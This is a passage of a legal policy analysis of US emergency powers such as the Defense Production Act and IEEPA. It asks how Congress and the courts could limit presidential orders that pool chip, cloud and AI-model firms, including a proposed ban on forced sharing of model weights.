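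Only the committees and the owner would receive the location of copied weights, because publishing it would help thieves. In some emergencies, even a firm's name could tell an attacker what the government had discovered. Congress could therefore allow a delay in the public version of the report, but not in the version for the committees, and it should end the delay before any vote on an extension. Members would also need staff with security clearances, since few legislators can judge claims about computing capacity or model security on their own.

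The clause would need a way to catch orders that a firm is happy to fill. Congress could require the firm to send the committees its own copy of every order, so that staff could compare the two sets. It could also withdraw the immunity in section 707 of the DPA for any unreported order. A startup that lost its computing time could then sue the cloud operator for breach of contract, so the operator's lawyers would have a reason to check that the order had been reported.

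Congress should also rule out the argument the government made about section 215. The ARTICLE ONE Act has suitable wording, which says that a vote to approve an emergency neither grants nor changes any statutory power. If a separation law included the same rule, a president could not treat Congress's vote to extend an order for computing time as agreement to a secret theory about model weights.

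## Whether courts rule in time

Under the illustrative statute, an emergency order to the chip designer, the cloud operator or the model developer ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it. The Supreme Court has seldom decided a case about emergency power that quickly. It took 55 days to end President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and more than a year to end the tariffs that President Trump first announced in February 2025. Both presidents lost, but their policies stayed in force until the Court ruled.

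### The steel seizure

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it began, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. This was a plain case of recombination, because the mills kept their separate owners but took directions from one official.

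The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government relied on the president's constitutional powers and did not claim that any statute allowed the seizure. Two laws, including the original Defense Production Act (DPA), let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

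In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. Truman gave the mills back, and the steelworkers struck for more than seven weeks.

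### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and lawyers now cite his separate opinion more than Black's. He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done on the subject. The last column applies his categories to an order pooling the three firms' assets.

| President's power | What Congress has done | Pooling the three firms' assets |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest | Authorized the act, expressly or by implication | The president cites the DPA, and no later law limits it |
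| Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | Neither granted nor denied the power | No statute covers the order, and no separation law exists |
| "Lowest ebb" | Opposed the act, expressly or by implication | A separation law forbids emergency orders that recombine the firms |

In the third category, a court can uphold the president only by finding that Congress has no authority over the subject. That finding would be hard to justify when the subject is the ownership and direction of private companies, so a statute forbidding recombination would greatly weaken a president's claim.

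A law that only restricted ownership might leave the DPA's powers intact, which would put the case in Jackson's first category, where he thought the president deserved "the strongest of presumptions". To avoid that, Congress would have to name the DPA among the powers it was overriding.

Even then, two of the six justices in the majority left some room for presidential action in a graver crisis. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the steel dispute was "not comparable to that of an imminent invasion or threatened attack". Justice Tom Clark thought a president must follow any procedure Congress has set for that type of crisis, but that without one, the president's power depends on how serious the crisis is. The majority needed at least one of their votes. A president could try to use Burton's distinction after a cyberattack on the power grid. Clark's reasoning suggests that a separation law would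 be safer if it said both what the president may not do after an attack and what the president may do, such as reserving computing time for 30 days.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 the president relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), reading its words "regulate" and "importation" as allowing tariffs on any country, at any rate, for any length of time. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026.

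Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that IEEPA lists nine things the president may do to imports, such as blocking or prohibiting them, none of which raises revenue. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The government's reading of the law would also have let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

The government also relied on the 1975 decision upholding President Nixon's import surcharge. Roberts answered that one limited ruling from a specialized appeals court had not settled what "regulate" meant. This makes it somewhat less likely that, if a separation law borrowed wording from the DPA, courts would apply old readings of that wording to it.

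The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to show clear authorization from Congress for an extraordinary power. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and saw no exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough. Because only three justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion, lower courts do not have to follow its view of emergency statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that even those three differ about what the doctrine is: Gorsuch sees a rule protecting Congress's power, while Barrett sees a way of finding the most natural reading of a law.

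Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He considered tariffs a normal way to regulate imports and did not want to extend the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute.

An AI company challenging a DPA order might therefore find more than three votes for the doctrine. An order to an American developer is mostly a domestic matter, so the dissenters' objection about foreign affairs would be weaker. They might still make a similar exception for military needs, since Kavanaugh wrote that Congress often wants the president to have flexibility in national security.

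The DPA's wording is a bigger problem for the company. The majority contrasted IEEPA with a 1962 trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary", wording it called "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". The DPA grants the power to allocate materials and services in very similar words. The tariff case also concerned taxation, a core power of Congress, whereas the DPA expressly allows the president to compel companies. The ruling would probably help the developer resist an unprecedented demand, such as an order to retrain its model, but would do little for a cloud operator that objected to a rated order for computing time.

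### What the administration did next

On the day of the ruling, President Trump announced a replacement for the IEEPA tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. No president had used Section 122 before, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. In the IEEPA litigation, the government had told an appeals court that it had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

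The Court of International Trade, which hears most tariff cases, ruled against the new surcharge as well. But the surcharge expired on July 24, when the 150 days ran out, and the appeal was still unresolved. In September, two businesses were still asking the appeals court to preserve their victory, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

By then the administration was moving to Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked* (Wiseman, 2026) describes it as a more durable option. The trade court heard a challenge to these tariffs on September 30. It was the third time in less than two years that opponents had asked judges to stop near-global tariffs (Goddard, *Trump's Latest Global Tariffs Face Trade Court Challenge*, 2026). A spice importer and a watch importer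 argued that the administration had not properly established its forced-labor cases against dozens of countries (News From The States, *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*, 2026). At the end of November, the law firm that had won the IEEPA case was considering another suit (Political Wire, *Law Firm That Beat Trump's Tariffs Weighs New Suit*, 2026).

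Kavanaugh had predicted that the ruling "might not substantially constrain" future tariffs. He was partly right, since the government found other statutes within hours. But those statutes have limits that the president had not accepted under IEEPA. Tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent in 2025, while Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent. Monthly customs receipts peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 and have run between about $22 billion and $25 billion since April 2026. The ruling moved the president to narrower powers, which is roughly what a reformer could hope for from a court.

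Other uses of IEEPA continued. In August the trade court let Trump use it to end the duty exemption for low-value packages, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. A ruling that the DPA does not allow forced retraining would likewise leave open whether the statute lets the government demand a copy of the model.

The Supreme Court did not say how importers would get their money back. An appeals court refused to delay the refund proceedings, S&P Global reported. In March, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled for an importer in a case that Donahue's *Current State of Play On Tariff Refunds* describes. He told customs officials to process the affected imports "without regard to the IEEPA duties", according to Freeman Law's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds*.

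The government owed $166 billion in tariff refunds and had paid $100 billion by early August (ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026)). In October it cleared nearly 16 million more imports for refunds in just over two weeks (Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*). The law firm Troutman warned that importers might get nothing if customs had finalized the duties on their shipments and they had not sued. In November the government was still arguing that the trade court could not order refunds for all importers (Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*).

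Financial harm is the easiest kind to reverse, yet the refunds have taken most of a year. A startup that lost a year of computing time could not get that year back, and money would fall far short of repairing the harm to a developer whose model weights had left its control.

### When judges defer

The best-known case of deference is *Korematsu v. United States*. In 1944 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in his California hometown after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. The majority accepted the military's claim that it could not quickly tell loyal residents from disloyal ones. About forty years later a federal judge threw out the conviction because the government had withheld evidence that undermined this claim.

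On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo from a detention camp. The government conceded that she was loyal, and the Court found that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the detention of loyal citizens. The Court examined closely whether the government had legal authority to detain her, although it would not question the army's view of the danger in *Korematsu*. But by then Endo had spent more than two years in the camps.

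*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. President Carter canceled court orders that had tied up Iranian assets and agreed to suspend American companies' lawsuits against Iran. The Court found that IEEPA authorized him to cancel the orders but not to suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, largely because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims. The 2026 tariff opinion called this decision "exceedingly narrow", but it shows how silence from Congress can help a president. If presidents regularly sponsored joint projects among the three firms and Congress never objected, government lawyers would probably cite that history as consent. A separation law could block that argument by stating that congressional inaction does not count as authorization.

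In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court voted five to four to uphold a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The immigration statute lets the president bar foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would harm the national interest. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause". The majority also declared *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Courts traditionally defer more at the border than in disputes with American companies, but the word "deems" in the DPA leaves as much to the president's opinion as "finds" does.

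Judges have several reasons to avoid deciding whether an emergency exists. Congress usually gives that decision to the president, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Supreme Court said it would not review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion. Judges also know less than the president about the threat, and if they wrongly deny that an attack is coming, people may die before anyone can correct the mistake. By contrast, judges routinely decide what a statute permits, and Congress can amend the statute if they misread it.

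In the tariff case, the government argued that no court could review the president's declaration of an emergency, and the majority decided the case without ruling on that argument. Roberts wrote that the Court had "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs".

Courts might scrutinize the use of emergency powers more closely if the trigger were more precise. Section 122 requires a balance-of-payments deficit, which economists distinguish from a trade deficit, and the businesses challenging the 2026 surcharge argue that the president confused the two. The Congressional Research Service had been unsure how far judges would defer to him on this. The illustrative statute's definition of an emergency is still fairly general. A judge could more easily enforce a trigger tied to facts, such as an attack that has disabled part of the power grid or a confirmed theft of model weights.

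### How long the cases took

The table counts days from the government's action. For the travel ban, it uses the third version, which the Supreme Court reviewed.

| Case | Government action | First ruling against it | Supreme Court judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | 22 days | 55 days |
| Suspension of claims against Iran | January 19, 1981 | None | 164 days |
| Travel ban | September 24, 2017 | 23 days | 275 days |
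| First IEEPA tariffs | February 1, 2025 | 116 days | 384 days |

The last row makes the trial court look slower than it was. Nobody filed the winning suit until April 14, after the worldwide tariffs, and the trade court ruled 44 days later. The company in the Iran case also waited until late April to sue, and the Supreme Court ruled about nine weeks later, which shows that the justices can act quickly when they think they must.

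Appeals courts caused more of the delay than trial judges did. In the steel case, an appeals court suspended the judge's order on the day he issued it, and in 2025 another appeals court suspended a lower-court order within a day. The illustrative clause gives a court 21 days to rule. Under that deadline, the first ruling in 1952 would have come only one day earlier, and the government would still have held the mills until June.

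### What an interim order can stop

Judges can act before they decide a case. A temporary restraining order blocks the disputed action for about two weeks, and a preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case. Before granting either, the judge considers who is likely to win, whether the plaintiff would suffer harm that money can't repair, and what the public interest requires. An appeals court can suspend an injunction by issuing a stay.

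Courts often answer the last question in the government's favor when the government claims a security need. The steel companies asked for an emergency order the day after the seizure, and a judge refused. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar in training because it gave more weight to the navy's readiness than to possible harm to whales.

The question about harm may favor a displaced startup. In *Youngstown* the government argued that the companies could claim compensation later. Black answered that the damage from running someone else's business would be hard or impossible to measure. He also noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything from the government for property that officials took unlawfully.

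An interim order can block the step that would be hardest to undo while letting the rest of the president's policy continue. When the Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to hear the steel case, it let the government keep the mills but barred Sawyer from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. In the Iran case, the trial judge ruled for the government but, while the company appealed, blocked the transfer of assets on which it had a legal claim.

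The same approach would suit the three firms. A judge could let the cloud operator keep running federal jobs but forbid anyone to copy the developer's weights. Copying them may take less time than arranging a hearing, and a later order to delete the copies would be hard to verify. Engineers would also still know what they had learned from studying a rival's model, whatever a court ordered.

### Obstacles for the three firms

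People who challenge federal agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which is less useful against DPA orders. Section 709 of the DPA exempts DPA regulations from the 1946 law's rulemaking requirements. It instead requires a 30-day public comment period, which officials can waive for temporary rules in urgent circumstances. A claim that the Commerce Department acted arbitrarily might survive, because section 709 does not mention the 1946 law's provisions on court review. But those provisions do not cover the president's own decisions, so a company would do better to argue that the order exceeds what the DPA permits.

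The immunity in section 707 applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. A startup that lost its computing time could therefore prove that the order was illegal and still collect nothing from the cloud operator. It might seek compensation from the government in the Court of Federal Claims, but according to Freeman Law, that court can award money but can't issue orders.

The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. If the case cannot go on without it, the judge dismisses the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of men killed in a bomber crash. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment.

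The privilege would interfere most with a dispute over facts, such as whether the government needs the weights. A dispute over whether the law ever allows officials to demand weights could go ahead with very little secret evidence, which is another advantage of a flat ban.

Courts can enforce these statutes only if someone sues. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An unwilling developer would qualify, and Anthropic went to court in its own dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. But if all three firms want the government's business, the most likely plaintiff is a customer that lost its place in the queue, and it may not know that a federal order was the reason. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was collecting their calls could not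 sue, because they could not show that it was.

Even an injured plaintiff may lack the right to enforce a particular statute. In July 2019 the Supreme Court let the government spend $2.5 billion on border wall sections while a lawsuit continued, saying the challengers probably had no right to sue over the spending law. President Biden stopped construction before the justices reached a final decision, so the temporary order effectively determined what got built.

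### What a review clause would need

The illustrative clause lets a firm or displaced customer sue and sets a standard of evidence and a 21-day deadline, but judging by the court record, it should probably be fuller.

| Element | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Any of the three firms may sue, and so may any customer or supplier that loses chips, computing time or model access because of the order | The border wall challengers probably had no right to sue |
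| Court | One named court can both stop orders and award money | Two companies were right about the tariffs in 2025 but had sued in the wrong court |
| Standard | Judges decide for themselves what the law means, and the government must support its facts with substantial evidence | Words such as "deems" and "finds" leave judges little to review |
| Deadline | The trial court has 21 days and the appeals court 21 more. An order lapses if no court has upheld it by then | Stays kept the steel seizure and the tariffs in force |
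| Pause | Nobody may move weights or data out of a firm, or permanently delete a customer's work, until a judge allows it | Judges cannot reliably reverse such acts |
| Relief | The court may cancel the order for everyone it affects and require proof that officials have deleted any copies | The government disputes refunds for importers who did not sue |

Congress can give displaced customers the right to sue, but it cannot let uninjured people sue. Losing computing time under a signed contract should count as an injury. The law could require the cloud operator to tell customers when a federal order has displaced them, so that they know why they lost the time.

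If no customer sued, Congress might want an official to sue instead. It already lets the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, sue when a president unlawfully withholds money that Congress has provided. It is uncertain whether the Constitution allows such suits, because the comptroller general works for Congress and has suffered no personal injury.

Courts can meet short deadlines, even with classified evidence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a company object to a surveillance directive, and a special court generally has about 30 days to decide. Congress has no good way to punish a judge who misses such a deadline, so the clause makes the order lapse instead. There is some precedent for this automatic consequence. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a law that suspended court orders over prison conditions if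 a judge took too long to decide whether to end them.

Defenders of broad emergency powers could fairly object that an order the country needs might then lapse because a court was slow. But one favorable ruling from the trial court within the 42 days would keep the order in force. If the government loses there and appeals, the clause should not let the order continue automatically, or the result could be the same as in 1952. The appeals court could still grant a stay, but only after finding that the government was likely to win.

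The deadline also has to fit the 30-day expiry date. Unless Congress extended it, an order would expire before the appeal ended, and courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide. The government could then reissue the order in the next crisis without a ruling on whether it was legal. Refund claims have prevented the dispute over expired tariffs from being dismissed, and a right to compensation for lost computing time could do the same for these orders. Congress would have to let customers claim that compensation from the government, because section 707 protects the operator from such claims.

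The pause will probably be the most contested part, because it takes effect before any judge has found a violation. It should therefore cover very few acts, and a judge should be available at any hour to approve a paused act, as judges already are for urgent search warrants. For example, if thieves had broken into the developer's systems, officials could ask that night to move the weights somewhere safer. The judge could allow the move on condition that officials log every copy and share the log with the developer.

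## Limits on forced sharing of data and model weights

Four of the guardrails regulate how a president uses an emergency power, while the ban on forced sharing removes one act from the power altogether. The difference matters when a guardrail fails. Congress can still learn something from a late report, and a court that rules late can still return the cloud operator's machines to its customers, but neither the report nor the ruling can retrieve model weights that somebody has already copied.

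### Why a copy outlasts the order

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, fill one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can send that file in a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes about 27 minutes. In the steel seizure case, the first ruling against the government came after 22 days, long enough for the same link to send the one-terabyte file nearly 2,400 times.

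When a 30-day order expires, the government loses its authority to demand another copy of the model weights but keeps the copy it already has. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the compulsion powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) as designed for steel mills and tank factories, and a steel mill goes back to its owner when the government leaves. A copy of the weights is worth most in the first months, when a rival or a federal project could use it in place of the developer's own service. The harm shrinks over the years as newer models overtake the weights and reduce their commercial value.

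A flat ban is easy for a judge to apply only if its definitions leave no gaps. The illustrative clause covers what an order requires a firm to give, but not what a firm hands over willingly. The DPA already has a process for that kind of voluntary sharing.

### How a section 708 agreement works

Section 708 of the DPA, which stays in force even when most of the Act lapses, lets companies cooperate under government sponsorship and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Under the U.S. Code, the president must start the process by finding a possible direct threat to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it, and can then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official.

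That official must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before talking to companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to begin. After an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", such as an attack on the power grid, the president may personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary. The official may then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government may publish the rules for the agreement later than usual.

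Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings chaired by the sponsoring official and attended by the attorney general and the FTC chairman, or their delegates. The government must announce each meeting seven days ahead. Outsiders may send in their views, and they may attend unless the official closes the meeting to protect, for example, classified information or trade secrets. Each meeting must be transcribed verbatim, and the public can read the transcript, with similar exceptions. The official would almost certainly close a meeting about AI weights.

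Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsor must certify that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. This test suits an agreement among rivals better than one among the chip designer, the cloud operator and the model developer. Those three don't sell the same product, so an antitrust lawyer might see little competition to lose. A separation law has the broader aim of keeping the stages of the industry under independent direction, and nobody in the section 708 process has to consider that.

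An agreement lasts five years, up from two before a 2009 amendment, and officials can renew it for another five years any number of times if they repeat the findings each time. One agreement with American shipping companies dates from 1997. Congress receives a copy of each agreement but does not vote on it. The attorney general or the sponsor can end an agreement at any time.

While the agreement lasts, a participant can answer an antitrust suit by proving that it acted within the agreement's terms. The defense fails if the other side shows that the participant's purpose was to break the antitrust laws. It also fails if the government has not "actively supervised" the agreement. Supervision stops companies from using the agreement as cover for a private cartel. The drawback for a separated industry is that firms get this legal protection only by accepting a common federal supervisor.

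Section 708 also provides a defense against suits for breach of contract. The cloud operator could use it if it dropped a startup's job mainly because of something it did under an agreement during an emergency, but it would still have to limit the damage as far as possible.

Whether section 708 excuses a violation of the separation rule could depend on where Congress puts the rule. The section's defense covers the "antitrust laws", which include the Clayton Act of 1914. If Congress wrote the rule as an amendment to that act, which would be a natural place for it, a firm could argue that an approved agreement excused a violation. Congress could avoid this problem by putting the rule in a separate statute or by adding a sentence that excludes it from section 708.

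### How agencies have used section 708

During the coronavirus pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored the *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). On May 12, 2020, FEMA announced a public meeting on the agreement. It received 34 comments and published the final text on August 17, 97 days after the announcement. Companies that joined could work out together how to make, allocate and distribute protective equipment, drugs and medical devices. They did the detailed work under separate "plans of action", each of which needed its own antitrust finding.

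FEMA kept the authority to decide. The committee's chair could settle questions about scarce supplies at his or her "sole discretion", and the permitted goals included any other activity that FEMA considered necessary against the pandemic. The companies kept their owners and could leave on 15 days' notice, but while they took part, one agency could coordinate production and distribution across the industry.

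The agreement handled data more carefully. Companies would generally send sensitive information to FEMA instead of to one another, and FEMA would combine the figures and remove names before passing them on. This works for inventories, because planners can still use a total without names, but it does not work for model weights. Nobody can usefully average two developers' models into an anonymous total, and an agency that receives the weights can run the model itself.

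The rules on deletion were weaker. When a company left a plan, FEMA would request that it delete the sensitive information it had received from others, unless a record-keeping rule required it to keep the information. The same agreement required participants to keep, for five years, all records "incorporating data or information received" under it. A company could therefore be legally required to keep much of what FEMA asked it to delete. The record-keeping rule exists so that antitrust officials can check for abuse, and it makes sense for minutes and emails. If it were applied to model weights, companies would have to keep the copies that a separation law most needs to eliminate.

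According to the Federal Register, the agreement was due to expire on August 17, 2025, unless officials ended or extended it. The Register also records two half-hour meetings in the autumn of 2021, so companies were still using the agreement more than a year after it began.

The Pentagon's munitions plan is less advanced. President Trump's June 2026 finding let the defense secretary arrange agreements, but the Federal Register text makes that authority depend on the usual antitrust consultation and approval. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, said it had taken nine months to get that far, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). He wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude", as Roque reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). The delay suggests that the process restrains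 the government somewhat, but it also means that a government in a hurry would look for a faster route.

A nuclear fuel agreement comes closer to what a president might want for AI, because it joins successive stages of one industry. The Department of Energy (2026) says its consortium has representatives from more than 90 companies, whose work ranges from milling uranium to reprocessing used fuel. The Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) cleared a revised agreement in April. One committee covers mining, conversion and enrichment, another covers fuel fabrication, recycling and reactors, and a third covers the workforce, the supply chain and finance. An agreement for the AI stack could copy this structure, with committees for chips, data centers and models.

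The Department of Energy also shortened the steps leading to its voluntary agreement. Citing urgent circumstances, it issued its procedural rules as an interim final rule, which took effect before it had considered public comments. Its *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025) gave the public one week in November to respond to the draft agreement.

### What trade secret law and compensation protect

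A developer's weights are valuable partly because they are secret, so they should qualify as a trade secret if the developer takes reasonable care to protect them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue someone who takes a trade secret improperly, but it exempts any "otherwise lawful" activity of the federal government. A developer that objected to an emergency order would have to show that the order was illegal for some other reason, and a ban on forced sharing would give it one.

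An older criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. It would deter an official from posting the weights online or secretly giving them to a competitor. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that companies cannot sue directly under this law, and it restricts disclosure more than it restricts the government's own use.

The DPA's confidentiality rule has a similar gap. It covers information the president collects under Title VII, but the president can lift it by determining that secrecy would harm national defense. H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine for breaking the rule from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would also stop presidents from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information. That would protect the people whose records are stored in the cloud operator's data centers, but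 it would not protect model weights.

A developer forced to share its data or model weights may have a constitutional right to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto, a chemical company, challenged 1978 amendments to pesticide law. It had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its products, and the amendments let the agency use one company's data when considering a competitor's application and publish some of the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay when it takes them.

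Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it submitted each study. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on it, and breaking the guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 amendments, because it knew by then how the agency might use the data. By the same logic, a separation law that guaranteed the confidentiality of weights would strengthen a developer's claim, while a law that gave advance notice that emergency copies might circulate could weaken it. The Court has since limited the reasoning about later submissions. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, it said that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return.

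Monsanto did not get an order stopping the disclosure. The Court said that a company that can sue for compensation afterward generally cannot block a taking for public use. It ruled this way even though it accepted that an owner who loses control of a secret loses the property itself.

Compensation doesn't keep the industry separated, even if it is fair to the developer. Suppose a court values the weights at $10 billion and the government pays. The developer's shareholders recover their loss, but a federal laboratory still has a model it can run on the designer's chips in the operator's data center. Congress would not need to hold a new vote on the payment, because a permanent fund normally covers court judgments against the United States. The price could also be much lower than $10 billion, because courts measure what the owner lost rather than what the taker gained, and a developer that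 can still sell its model to everyone else may have lost little.

The right to compensation also belongs to the owner, who can give it up. A developer that wants a large federal contract might hand over its weights for nothing. The people a separation law is supposed to protect, such as startups and voters, would have no property claim.

### Two wartime pools

In 1917 the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held the most important American aircraft patents and disagreed about who owed whom. Historians dispute how badly this held up production. As the country entered the First World War, a government advisory committee helped arrange a patent pool that, from July, let members of the new Manufacturers Aircraft Association use one another's patents. Members paid a royalty that began at $200 per airplane, most of which went to the two companies.

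The war ended 16 months later, but the pool lasted 58 years. The Wrights' main patent expired in 1923, and by then members were contributing newer ones. They had little reason to leave, since each could use its competitors' inventions without fearing a lawsuit. The Justice Department eventually argued that the pool discouraged members from competing in research, and an antitrust case ended it in 1975. Compensation, such as the royalties paid here, can make a pool more durable because it keeps the owners content.

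The synthetic rubber program began in December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Japan was about to cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tire makers agreed to share patents and technical information under a federal agency. The government paid for the plants, and private companies ran them. Oil and chemical companies made the ingredients and rubber companies combined them, so the program coordinated several stages of production. Output rose from almost nothing to more than 700,000 tons in 1945. The program is a strong example in support of the view that pooling is sometimes worthwhile.

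The government still owned the plants ten years after World War II because Congress wanted to be sure of a rubber supply and the Korean War delayed a sale. In 1953 Congress set up a commission to sell the plants, told the attorney general to review the sales for antitrust problems and gave either chamber a chance to reject the plan. The government sold nearly all of the plants in 1955, mostly to companies that had been running them. Although the sale separated the property fairly cleanly, competitors had spent years making rubber from a common recipe, and the sale could not separate that shared knowledge.

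Two well-known cases cannot show how long pools usually last, but the nature of the assets helps explain why sharing is harder to undo than a seizure. Tracks and factories can be handed back or sold, and the railroads returned to their owners a little over two years after Woodrow Wilson took them. Shared inventions and know-how stay shared, and in both of these pools the government had to act deliberately to end even the formal arrangement. Model weights would be harder still, because patents are public and expire and factories are hard to hide, while a copy of the weights can be kept unnoticed on a backup drive.

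### Elements of a sharing clause

The illustrative ban is one sentence long. A version that could withstand a determined administration would need at least five parts, and officials could try to get around each of them.

| Element | Possible wording | Likely attempt at evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Covered assets | Weights in whole or part, including compressed, encrypted or retrained versions; training data and code; customer data; and outputs that anyone collects to train another model. Security records needed to trace an attack are exempt | Officials collect the model's answers and call the purpose analysis |
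| Covered recipients | Any other company and any federal agency, laboratory or contractor. No agency may act as a go-between. The rule applies to orders and to voluntary agreements | The firms lend staff to one federal office, and no file changes hands |
| Safety exception | Officials may test a model that poses a specific danger of mass harm, or recover a stolen one, if a judge finds that testing on the developer's machines would not work. The exception lasts 14 days, renewable once | Officials describe a development project as a safety test |
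| Isolation | A copy stays on machines with no outside connection, under logs that the owner can read. Nobody may retrain it or use it for any other work | One federal administrator runs the machines of all three firms |
| Audited deletion | Within seven days after the exception ends, officials delete every copy, every backup and every model built from them. An independent auditor checks. No record-keeping law justifies keeping weights | Somebody keeps a copy that never appeared in the log |

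The rule on go-betweens is meant to address the FEMA model. If the clause covered only transfers between firms, the developer could give its weights to an agency, which could then install them in the operator's data center.

Applying the rule to voluntary agreements could restrict sharing that AI companies have good reasons to do. According to Just Security, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate to a limited extent through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Closer work involving unreleased models and private safety research may face more antitrust uncertainty, according to Lawfare. A section 708 agreement could reduce that uncertainty. The clause should leave companies free to exchange test results, warnings and research findings, and reserve its strict rules for weights and bulk data.

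Under the safety exception, testing starts on the developer's own machines because testers can learn a great deal from a model without holding its weights. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes an arrangement in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses cybersecurity and misuse risks before models reach the public. This work mostly needs generous access and the company's cooperation. A copy becomes necessary when the company refuses or when intruders control its systems, and a judge can check such facts in a few hours. Judging whether a project is "really" about safety takes longer, so the ban on any other use of the copy matters more than the label officials choose. A federal laboratory gains little from a false safety claim if it cannot run the model for its own work or build on it.

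A deletion requirement has to cover models built from the copy, or the laboratory could retrain the weights slightly and keep the result. The FTC set some precedent in a 2021 settlement that required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. An auditor can inspect every machine in the log, but nobody can prove that no unlogged copy exists. The main safeguard is therefore to keep the copy off outside networks from the start, which leaves far fewer places to search.

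### Outputs, staff and a shared data center

The government could use a developer's model to train its own without taking the weights. It could issue a rated order for ordinary access, send the model millions of questions, and train on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The new model would usually be weaker than the original, but it might be good enough for the president's project. A ban on moving files would not cover distillation, and it would be absurd to ban the government from receiving outputs, since producing them is the model's purpose.

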